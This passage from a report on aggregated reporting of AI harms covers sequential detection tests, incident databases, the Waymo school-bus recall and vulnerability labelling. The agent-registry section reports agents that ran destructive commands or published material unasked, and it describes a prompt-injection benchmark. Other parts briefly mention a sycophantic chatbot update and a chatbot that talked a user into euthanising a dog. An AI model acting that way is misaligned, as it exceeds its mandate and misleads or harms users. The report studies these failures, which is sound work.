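Adding groups has little effect on either test, because the thresholds depend on the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 29 groups to 10,000 raises the betting threshold from 5.7 to 11.5. An analyst can also rerun a test on the same reports with a higher β and keep the same guarantee. It therefore makes sense to start with a low β and raise it after an alarm to see how large an excess the reports support.

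### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai, Gradu and colleagues replayed reports from VAERS, the US vaccine reporting system, in the order they arrived. They kept the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis and defined 29 groups by age, sex or both. They took each group's share of the reference population from federal data on vaccine coverage. These data gave age and sex separately, so they estimated the share of, say, men aged 18–29 by multiplying the share aged 18–29 by the share of men.

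With α = 0.1, every version of the test flagged men aged 18–29 first. The table shows how many reports each one needed and the date in 2021 when it would have raised the alarm:

| Test | β = 2 | β = 2.5 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based, approximate | 34 (22 February) | 49 (10 March) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting-style | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Count-based, strict | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) | 111 (20 April) |

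The tests flagged boys aged 12–17 after 241 to 612 reports, between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators authorised a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 only around 10 May, so the tests could hardly have flagged this group earlier.

The order in which the reports arrived could have favored the tests by chance, so the researchers also shuffled the reports 100 times and ran the tests on each ordering with β = 2. Within the first 100 reports, the approximate count-based test flagged at least one group in all 100 runs, the betting-style test in about 80 and the strict count-based test in about 20.

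These are small numbers of reports for such a specific finding, but the replay benefited from hindsight. The researchers already knew to select myocarditis, while an official in early 2021 would have needed published case reports to suggest it. The alarms also don't show that the vaccine caused the myocarditis. Myocarditis is more common in young men even without vaccination, so they would probably have sent a disproportionate share of the reports anyway. Existing monitoring usually deals with this by comparing reports with the historical rate of the illness. In this experiment, Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried only to show that the group's rate of myocarditis was above zero, which is easier. An alarm at β = 2 shows this if, in every group, people without the illness report at no more than twice the population's average reporting rate.

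An investigation by The BMJ found that the public version of VAERS contains only initial reports, while the agencies keep updates and corrections in a separate system. Any analysis of the public data would therefore still count cases that doctors later ruled out. This would bias the comparison if doctors ruled out more cases in some groups than in others.

### Mortgage refusals with simulated reports

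The vaccine data could not show whether the tests find the right groups when reporting is uneven, because nobody knows the true rates of harm. The second experiment in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* used US mortgage applications from 2019, for which every outcome is on record. Journalists had already found large racial disparities in these data after accounting for applicants' finances.

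The researchers took about 183,000 applicants from three of the largest lenders and formed 115 groups from combinations of race, sex and age. They defined harm as a refusal despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. No real complaints existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants:

- *Healthy finances report most.* The probability of reporting was 0.9 for applicants with healthy debt ratios and fell to 0.1 for those with the worst. Most reports therefore described real harm.
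- *Everyone reports.* All refused applicants reported, whatever their finances.
- *Weak finances report most.* The probabilities ran the other way, so most reports came from people whose refusal did not count as harm.

They ran each test 100 times on shuffled reports with α = 0.1. Each cell below gives the average number of reports before the first alarm, followed by the average true relative risk of the group that the test flagged:

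| β | Who reports | Count-based, approximate | Betting-style | Count-based, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Healthy finances most | 85; 1.62 | 638; 1.70 | 2,002; 1.67 |
| 1.2 | Everyone | 69; 1.59 | 519; 1.65 | 1,546; 1.60 |
| 1.2 | Weak finances most | 60; 1.50 | 403; 1.65 | 1,065; 1.53 |
| 1.6 | Healthy finances most | 886; 1.68 | 4,157; 1.82 | 11,755; 1.73 |
| 1.6 | Everyone | 586; 1.69 | 2,714; 1.75 | 7,410; 1.72 |
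| 1.6 | Weak finances most | 271; 1.05 | 1,688; 1.71 | 4,668; 1.72 |

In most settings, the flagged groups did have more refusals of healthy applicants. The exception was an average relative risk of 1.05, where the approximate test flagged groups with almost no excess harm. This is consistent with the formula, because when applicants with weak finances reported most, the most report-prone group had a report-to-incidence ratio 2.7 times the average, so β = 1.6 guaranteed a relative risk of only 1.6 / 2.7 = 0.59. An analyst with real reports would not have known that the guarantee was so weak.

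Another problem is that the approximate test is fast partly because its threshold is too low for small groups. For a group with 0.2% of the applicants and β = 1.2, two of the first 50 reports are enough to pass the threshold. A group exactly at the limit would produce two or more about 0.7% of the time, roughly eight times the error that the correction for 115 groups allows. The researchers required at least 50 reports before any alarm, but that is too few for groups this small. The betting-style test seems the best choice of the three, since it keeps its guarantee and needed less than half as many reports as the strict count-based test.

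Guaranteeing that a flagged group faces excess risk takes many more reports than correctly identifying the group. Even when people with healthy finances reported most, one group's ratio was 1.4 times the average, so β had to be above 1.4 to guarantee any excess risk. Raising β to 1.8 would guarantee a relative risk of about 1.29, but the betting-style test then needed 16,425 reports on average, compared with 638 at β = 1.2. The strict count-based test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of the 100 runs. Since the tests at β = 1.2 mostly found the right groups anyway, a low β is reasonable if an alarm leads to an investigation, but a lawsuit would need stronger evidence.

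### Disproportionality ratios from drug safety

Drug regulators have long used simpler calculations that need no reference population. *SurVigilance* (2025), which describes an application for accessing drug-safety databases from several countries, lists the main ones, including the *proportional reporting ratio* and the *reporting odds ratio*. Both compare the mix of problems reported for one product with the mix reported for others. Suppose a database contains these complaints about chatbots:

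| | Wrong dose | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |

Wrong doses make up 15% of the complaints about the pharmacy chatbot and 3.3% of the complaints about the others. The two ratios are:

proportional reporting ratio = (30 / 200) / (60 / 1,800) = 4.5

reporting odds ratio = (30 × 1,740) / (170 × 60) = 5.1

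If the pharmacy's customers were ten times as likely to complain about everything, neither ratio would change. But both ratios are unstable when there are few reports. For example, a single complaint where the analyst expected 0.1 gives a ratio of 10. Bayesian versions pull such ratios towards 1 until more reports arrive.

A high proportional reporting ratio shows that a complaint is unusually common among a product's complaints, not that the product causes more harm. If the pharmacy chatbot had an outage and 800 more customers complained about the outage, wrong doses would fall to 3% of complaints about the chatbot and the ratio would fall to 0.9, even though the doses would be no safer than before.

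The comparison products can also hide a problem. *Wiseman Testimony*, a witness statement to a US Senate committee, calls this *masking*. If both Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines cause myocarditis, including Pfizer's reports in the baseline can make Moderna's look normal. The testimony is criticising how US agencies monitored vaccines, but the arithmetic holds whether or not that criticism is right. If another chatbot built on the same model as the pharmacy chatbot enters the database with 2,000 complaints, 15% of them about wrong doses, the pharmacy chatbot's ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.6. Masking is a serious weakness for AI because so many products share a few models. An analyst should leave products with the same underlying model out of the baseline, which is possible only if the reports identify the model.

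These ratios are useful for finding which product has an unusual problem in a large database covering many products. The sequential tests suit a mechanism that collects reports about one system to find out which people that system harms most. A ratio recalculated every week also needs its own correction for repeated testing.

### Unknown users and uneven reporting

Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, sex and age, but a chatbot company may know none of these for its users. Dai and colleagues would also let users' loved ones report, and no company has a count of them. Even modest errors in a group's estimated share of users matter. If Spanish speakers were 15% of users rather than 10%, their 20% of reports would give a β of 1.33, and with b at 1.25 the bound on their relative risk would fall from 1.6 to 1.07.

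The reports may not identify the groups either, in which case it is impossible to calculate each group's share of reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents related to children, but its records do not distinguish harm to a child who used the system from harm to another child, a caregiver or an institution.

Groups don't have to be demographic, though. Dai, Gradu and colleagues point out that a vaccine's batch could define a group, which would help to find a manufacturing fault. For an AI system, groups could be defined by model version, app, language setting or account type. A company's logs contain each group's exact share, so the tests would probably be easiest to use with these groups.

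Deliberate misuse may have no usable reference population. Mengesha and colleagues note that attackers do not declare their activity and that failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Where some data on use exist, comparing two periods instead of two groups cancels out any reporting bias that stays constant. One analysis did this with its own estimates of chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2024 and 2025, allowing for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm and 1.5 in the exposure. It found a 58.6% probability that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, a 9.8% probability that both were rising, and a 31.6% probability that the trend was unclear. This is a weak conclusion given a threefold rise in exposure, but it reflects the uncertainty in the estimates.

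The hardest number to justify is b, because nobody observes how many harmed people stay silent. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating how far unreported incidents could change a result. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine reports, 200 of them from Spanish speakers, and 90% of harm goes unreported. Anywhere from none to all of the 9,000 unreported cases might involve Spanish speakers, so their relative risk could be anywhere between 0.2 and 9.2. Bounds calculated without assumptions about who stays silent are therefore of little use when most people do not report.

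The same paper suggests the *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √(2 × 1), or about 3.4, so a hidden factor such as age would have to be associated that strongly with both language and harm. But the E-value overstates how well the result withstands differences in reporting. If Spanish speakers' report-to-incidence ratio is twice the average, that explains the whole excess by itself.

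A more promising approach is to estimate b from a problem that affects every group equally. If the chatbot goes down for everyone and Spanish speakers send 15% of the complaints, they seem to report about 1.5 times as readily as the average user. Their 20% of wrong-dose reports would then suggest a relative risk of about 1.33. Vaccine researchers do something similar with *negative controls*, which are health problems that the vaccine cannot cause. But people may not report every problem equally readily. Someone who complains about an outage may hesitate to tell a company about a child's overdose.

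### New versions, publicity and false reports

The tests accumulate evidence over time, so reports about an old version of a system can delay the detection of harm in a new one. Suppose one version of the chatbot treats both languages equally and gathers 200 reports, 10% of them from Spanish speakers. A gambler who always uses λ = 0.5 would have about one cent left of the original dollar. If the next version harmed Spanish speakers more and they sent 20% of reports, the test would need about 480 new reports to flag them, instead of the 270 it would need if it started fresh. The real algorithm would lose less because it lowers its bets, but its bets would then be too small when the new version starts.

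Restarting the test with each version avoids this but increases the overall chance of a false alarm. Ten tests with a 10% error rate each have up to a 65% chance of producing at least one. The analyst can divide α among the versions, but this raises the thresholds. Some versions also disappear before the test can finish. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update after about a week.

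Publicity distorts the comparison only if it raises reporting by a larger factor in some groups than in others. For example, if a Spanish-language news programme doubled the reporting rate among Spanish speakers, they would send 18% of reports even if the chatbot harmed both groups equally, and their relative risk would appear to be 1.8.

AI incidents get uneven attention. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, of which 29.8% had a single report while a few had very many. Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for uneven attention when modelling deepfakes by including the volume of Google searches for the word. But this could remove part of the real trend, since people may search for deepfakes more when there are more of them.

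Coordinated false reports are harder to deal with because an attacker can use them to make b as large as they like. Starting from $1 and always using λ = 0.5, the betting-style test would flag Spanish speakers after 16 consecutive reports from them, which a group of friends could send in an afternoon. False reports can also hide a problem. If Spanish speakers had sent 200 of 1,000 reports, 600 fake complaints from other users would bring their share down to the 12.5% limit.

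An administrator can make both attacks harder by accepting only reports attached to a real conversation and by limiting how many each account can send. Neither measure stops a user from making the chatbot fail on purpose and reporting it, so someone should read a sample of the reports that triggered an alarm before acting on it.

### Groups that nobody listed

The sequential tests can flag only groups that the analyst named in advance. If the chatbot fails mainly for people who type on old phones, and the analyst did not name that group, no number of reports will trigger an alarm for them. Dai, Gradu and colleagues hope for methods for forming hypotheses as the reports arrive.

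Choosing groups after seeing the data is risky because comparing enough groups will nearly always turn up an apparent difference. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (2026) studied reviews that looked for subgroup differences in the accuracy of medical tests. Reviews that found a significant difference had examined a median of 5 variables, compared with 1.5 in reviews that found none, although both sets of reviews covered about the same number of studies.

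Recent work in medical statistics offers partial solutions. *Tree-based scan statistics* test many outcomes of a drug at once, arranged in a hierarchy from broad to specific, so the analyst does not have to guess which one matters. *A tree-based scan statistic for database studies with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) explains that analysts still remove outcomes from the tree beforehand if the drug could not plausibly cause them. A chatbot's failures could form a similar tree, from health advice to medicine doses to children's doses. This would widen the search for kinds of harm but would not discover new groups of people.

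*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) simulates clinical trials in which software searches for a harmed subgroup, and compares a corrected estimate of the harm with a naive one that ignores the search. The method does not apply directly to a database of reports, because a trial follows all of its patients, including those who stay well.

With existing tools, the analyst can search existing reports for suspicious groups, then start a new test of those groups using only later reports. The guarantee holds because the later reports played no part in choosing the groups. Waiting for later reports delays the alarm, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Since a long list of groups weakens the betting-style test only slightly, it is better to begin with hundreds of plausible groups and use this two-stage search only for groups nobody thought of.

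## What collections of AI reports have revealed

The tests in the last section need one system, a known group of users and a steady supply of reports. Published studies of AI incidents rarely have any of these. Most rely on news articles about hundreds of unrelated systems, so they show which failures reached the press and how people reacted. A few projects have collected many reports about a single product.

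### Who causes harm and who suffers it

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, found by searching the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles that collection. Two of the researchers recorded who was harmed in each incident, the kind of harm and what went wrong, and they discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

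Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography, contributed to 198 of the incidents (40%), more than any other cause. Problematic data collection contributed to 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI to 80, and hallucination to 56. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. For example, several magazines received so many machine-written stories that their editors closed their submission pages. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

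Checking a model's accuracy mainly protects its users and does nothing for a teenager whose classmates put her face on a nude body. Li and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to protect people who are not their customers, so outside bodies probably have to reward or enforce that protection.

An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found the opposite. The vast majority harmed the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, since people usually make deepfakes to deceive or humiliate someone else. But how researchers define a user probably matters too. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) labelled the harmed groups in all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025, whatever the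 type of AI, and found that users were among those harmed in only 35% of them. It had a separate category for people who encountered a system while doing something else, such as applying for a job, and another analyst might have called some of those people users.

Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when the sources did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong. Their totals may therefore include harm that never happened.

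Whenever the sources identified the tool behind fake nude images, it used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. Earlier research had already found this pattern, but because it points to a specific component, a model's developer could act on it.

Systems that generate video, voice or images account for about half of recent incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. However, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database. It therefore draws on the same news reports and is not independent evidence of the importance of deepfakes.

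### What happens after an incident

Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged articles that contain an official response from a system's developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 articles about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read all 638 articles about those incidents and found that 97% of the tagged articles did not meet the editors' definition. Only five were official statements a company made on its own initiative.

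Most of the others recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a spokesperson, who often blamed someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said a supplier had assured it that humans had written them. The developer of a sepsis alarm with a high error rate said hospitals could adjust it.

The five official statements included Microsoft's post about Tay, a chatbot that began tweeting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a company's report on a security robot that had hit a toddler. The companies promised to learn from their mistakes but did not say what they had learned or would do differently, so an engineer at another company could not have used these statements to avoid the same failure.

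The results in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* look much more encouraging. Its dataset contains 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article. A language model listed the actions people had taken after each incident, according to the article, and 71% of entries had at least one. For the AI Incident Database alone, the figure was 95%, whereas Richards and colleagues found tagged responses for only 5% of incidents in the same database.

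Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The language model counted actions by anyone, including lawsuits, police investigations, apologies and promises. For example, from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, it extracted YouTube's statement that thousands of people would work around the clock to flag content. The dataset does not show whether YouTube kept that promise or whether the work helped. Together, the studies suggest that someone nearly always reacts to a publicised incident, but the company responsible rarely explains it in public.

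Investigation of the incident was the most common label in all three databases. Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of the classified records, depending on the database, and companies denied or avoided responsibility in 3% to 4%. The last figure is probably too low, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Engineers' repairs are seldom reported either, so the totals can't show which remedies are common inside companies or which ones work. The researchers did not remove duplicates across the databases, so one well-known lawsuit could be counted three times.

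Richards and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that an identifiable company does not make accountability more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses. That gap amounts to about six incidents and could be due to chance. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. This gap is too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects public outcry. About 80% of such incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged articles record how people other than the developer or deployer reacted.

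The individual histories are more informative than these percentages. At a high school in New Jersey, students circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. A parent wrote to other parents, who organised meetings and demanded more from the school. The principal promised to raise awareness. The police opened an investigation but could not recover any of the images. The local council then acknowledged the incident, and people began calling for new laws. A legislator can see from this sequence where existing remedies were not enough.

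### Harm and demonstrations among AI agents

Real harm occurred in 184 of the Agent Incident Registry's 487 records, or 38%. Kumar and colleagues show that this share depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
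| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers had disclosed twice as many vulnerabilities with the same results, the share of records with real harm would have fallen from 38% to 27%, even though agents would have been no safer.

The registry also seems to show that autonomy is dangerous. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share involving real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for copilots that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous agents. A company might take this as strong evidence for requiring approval before each action.

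But 76 of the 83 records about assistants were vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, while more than half of the records about fully autonomous agents were attacks or safety failures, which almost always do. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the pattern almost disappeared. The share of records involving real harm became 42% for assistants, 41% for copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. These data therefore do not show that approval steps are worthwhile, though they may be.

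A few prolific publishers also affect the results. Of the 336 records, 24% involve real harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific research site, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

The registry's most useful result came when Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents. In each of InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases, an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, including agents that ran destructive commands or published material without being asked. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent case and still delete a company's database. This result does not depend on any of the shares above, because a single well-documented failure is enough to show this gap in the benchmark, however unrepresentative the registry may be.

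### What news coverage leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI was involved, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

Differences at each filter multiply. Suppose an American chatbot's shocking answer has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters, and an unfair credit decision in a country with little English-language media has a 40% chance. About 26% of the shocking answers would enter the database, but only 0.4% of the unfair credit decisions. An analyst who compared the totals would overestimate the frequency of shocking answers relative to unfair credit decisions by a factor of 64.

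Richards and colleagues found that 35% of incidents in the AI Incident Database involved one of 16 large technology companies. A large share is not surprising, because these companies have billions of users. The database alone isn't enough to determine how much of that share comes from the companies' size, their conduct or press coverage.

The interests of a few contributors also shape what the database contains. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, but warned that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. Almost all of the database's material is in English.

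Even the number of articles attached to an incident is a poor measure of public attention. Richards and colleagues heard from one prolific submitter who stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing or time ran out. This may be another reason autonomous vehicles have a larger share of the database's reports than of its incidents.

Harm that builds up over months or years, such as dependence on a chatbot or the loss of critical thinking, is largely missing from the databases. Li and colleagues note that both of their sources exclude it by defining an incident as a single event. Such harm may fall mainly on users, so if the databases captured it, the finding that generative AI mostly harms people who do not use it might weaken or even reverse.

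All of this makes rising totals hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. By November the total had risen 30%, to about 18,935. A raw count does not show how much of the increase came from more use, more coverage or more harm per use.

### When a count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues use counts from incident databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, reasoning that the true amount cannot be less than what has been recorded. They acknowledge that databases count some events more than once, but argue that so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably too low for most kinds of harm.

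A simple formula shows when this holds:

true number of cases = entries × share of entries that are genuine and distinct / share of true cases captured

Suppose a database has 100 entries about a kind of harm, but only 40 describe separate, genuine cases. If those 40 are a tenth of all cases, the true number is 400, and 100 is a lower bound. If they are half of all cases, the true number is 80, and 100 is too high. The number of entries is a lower bound only if the share of all cases that the database captures is no larger than the share of its entries that are separate and genuine.

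Their own study of chatbots and self-harm casts doubt on the claim that counts of reported incidents are a hard lower bound. Only three of the 77 matching OECD entries for 2025, or about 4%, were genuine and distinct cases. The 77 entries would be a lower bound on such cases only if the monitor captured less than 4% of them. That may be true, since many families never learn what a relative said to a chatbot, but it is an assumption about underreporting.

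The AI Incident Database's total of at least 10,014 harmful conversations for the same year is no more reliable. Three of the 12 matching entries were safety tests. Two composite entries account for most of the total, and one of them concerned chatbot personas that someone had judged to promote self-harm and other dangers. A persona may have had thousands of conversations or none, so the number of personas doesn't establish a minimum number of conversations.

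An analyst can get a real lower bound by checking each entry by hand and keeping only separate events with good evidence of harm and of the AI's part in it. For individual cases of self-harm in the OECD's data, this gives one in 2024 and three in 2025. Even these figures don't show that harm rose, because they are only minimums, and the true number could have fallen from 1,000 to 500. They are also far below the estimated number of harmful conversations, which was in the millions. But they do establish that the harm occurs, which is enough to justify looking for better data.

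### YouTube recommendations and drivers' pay

According to Dai and colleagues, the administrator of aggregated individual reporting can be the company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a non-profit or a government body. FairFare and Mozilla's RegretsReporter are both outside projects.

As described earlier, reports from RegretsReporter's volunteers pointed to YouTube's recommendation algorithm and suggested that the problem was worse for non-English speakers. A news database could hardly have produced either finding, because articles about disturbing videos seldom explain how each viewer came to see them, and English-language reporters are least likely to notice a problem that mainly affects people who speak other languages.

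However, the volunteers were not a random sample of YouTube's audience. People who install an extension to report bad recommendations may already distrust YouTube's recommendations, and volunteers in some countries may have reported more readily than in others. The comparison between languages therefore depends on the same assumption about reporting rates as the sequential tests. Mozilla also could not change the algorithm, so it could only publish its findings.

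The pay data that ride-hailing drivers contribute to FairFare are closer to measurements than to complaints. A driver does not have to notice that a particular fare was unfair, which removes one of the main reasons people fail to report harm. Drivers who suspect they are underpaid may still be more likely to join.

FairFare influenced legislation and drivers' organising, which changed the rules and the drivers' bargaining position but not the pay algorithm itself. Its statistics were also specific enough to be useful in an argument with a company, because they described what that company's own drivers earned.

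### Waymo and stopped school buses

The clearest example of accumulated reports leading to a change in a system comes from automated driving. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October.

The agency had one documented incident but also knew roughly how much the cars drove. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week, according to the agency's opening notice. Based on this mileage and its discussions with Waymo, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

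The school district in Austin, Texas, had much of the missing evidence because its buses carry cameras. On 20 November it sent Waymo a letter alleging that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times that school year, The Washington Times reported. Waymo announced a voluntary recall on 5 December. It said its recent software fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

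The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the case page of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. It was a software update, so the cars did not have to go to a garage. The fault could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it.

By late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 illegal passings, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The NTSB then opened its own investigation. In March its investigators reported that an error in remote assistance had allowed one of the cars to pass a bus (School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*, 2026). An update to the driving software might not prevent that kind of mistake, but observers can't distinguish such a passing from one caused by the software, so both are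 included in the same count.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents that the agency had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the software update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency has not published the total number of incidents. The query will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query was still open in mid-November, and opening it does not mean that the agency has found a defect in the update.

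Most of the incidents came after the update, but this is weak evidence that the update failed to reduce them. The original investigation had been open for one month when Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, and it continued for almost a year afterwards. Most of the incidents could easily fall in the longer period even if the update had made them much rarer. To measure any improvement, the agency would need the number of passings per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the update. Still, the later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, and passing a stopped school bus is serious enough that even a low rate may be unacceptable.

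An earlier NHTSA investigation of Waymo examined 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. None led to reported injuries. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in 2024 after one hit a utility pole, and 1,212 in May 2025 to help its software detect barriers such as chains and gates. The agency then closed the case. Twenty-two reports would be very few for a news database, but these concerned one company's driving system, and the company could change the software in all of its cars.

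### Why some findings led to changes

The collections about one system gave people information they could use to change that system, or at least to argue for a change. The Waymo reports identified the manoeuvre, the operator and the date of the attempted fix, so investigators could ask whether the fix had worked. They could not follow up in the same way on the finding that malicious use contributes to 40% of generative AI incidents, because those incidents involve many tools and many users.

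Authority also made a difference. NHTSA could question Waymo about its cars and open a formal investigation, but Mozilla had no such authority over YouTube. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies usually know more than regulators about their products' risks, and that US agencies, including NHTSA, already have recall and enforcement powers that apply to AI.

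A regulator with enough authority may not need many reports to act. In 2023, a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* recounts that OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after remedying several of the violations.

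This comparison makes collections about one system look more effective than they are, because RegretsReporter, FairFare and the Waymo case are well known partly for what they achieved, and projects that gathered reports but changed nothing are harder to find. Complaints to the US consumer bureau also name the company responsible, yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing them. Reports about one system can lead to action only if someone is willing and able to take it.

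Broad news collections are more useful than deep ones when no single party is responsible for a problem, provided that nobody treats their totals as rates. When nobody knows who made a deepfake or with which tool, there is no product to recall, but a broad collection can show legislators that the same thing has happened in many schools. It can also give people who design tests examples of failures they have not thought of.

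News reports can also prompt the more specific kind of inquiry. The federal investigation of Waymo began with a video of one car in Atlanta, and a school district's cameras supplied many of the later cases. An incident database could have recorded the same cases as one incident with linked variants, but its editors could not have obtained Waymo's records or opened a formal inquiry into whether its recall had worked.

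## Identifiers, weakness lists and severity scores from software security

Software security routinely collects the kind of detail that made the Waymo reports useful. Companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year in a common format, so an analyst can compare them without going back to the original reports. Much of that format would suit AI flaws too, but it assumes a product with visible versions, a mistake an engineer can locate and an attacker who exploits it. Many AI failures lack at least one of these.

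### The five labels on one vulnerability

Suppose the pharmacy chain's online shop runs on PharmaShop, a software package that a small supplier sells to many retailers. A researcher finds that version 4.2 can run text typed into its search box as a database command, which would let a stranger read every customer's orders.

The vulnerability first needs a *CVE identifier*, which is only a name, made up of "CVE", a year and a number. A *CVE Numbering Authority* issues it. These authorities are organisations, often software suppliers, that the CVE Program allows to issue identifiers for a defined set of products. If none of them covers PharmaShop, an authority of last resort can issue the identifier.

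The record also needs the product's name in a form that software can match. *Common Platform Enumeration* (CPE) provides one:

`cpe:2.3:a:examplesoft:pharmashop:4.2:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`

The letter "a" stands for application, and the supplier, product and version follow. The asterisks mean that the remaining fields, such as language, can have any value. A retailer's scanning tool can compare this name with a list of installed software and raise an alert if it finds a match.

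The weakness type comes from CWE and is here CWE-89, SQL injection, the general mistake of letting outside text change a database command. CWE's four levels, from broadest to narrowest, are pillars, classes, bases and variants. MITRE recommends a base or variant label wherever possible, because a broad label gives a developer little idea what to change. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) explains that a vulnerability record shows where a problem appeared, while the weakness type helps explain what allowed it.

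The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. The analyst rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56), and then rates how easy the attack is. In version 3.1, if the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

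impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × access route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

A stranger could read PharmaShop's orders but not change them or shut down the shop, so C is 0.56 and the other two are 0. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. The attack is simple, works over the internet, and needs neither an account nor a user's help, so all four factors take their highest values. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The score is 7.5, which is "high" on the CVSS scale. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is.

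Finally, if someone attacks a shop through this vulnerability, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can add it to the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (KEV) catalog, which it began in 2021. The catalog separates vulnerabilities that attackers have used from the much larger number that people have only found.

Cattell and colleagues note that CVE began in 1999, but CPE, CWE and CVSS were not formally established until the mid-2000s. A reporting system for AI flaws could similarly start by giving each flaw an identifier and add the other labels later.

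### How MITRE calculates the CWE Top 25

Each year MITRE uses these labels to rank the weaknesses behind recent vulnerabilities. The latest ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025 (MITRE, *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025).

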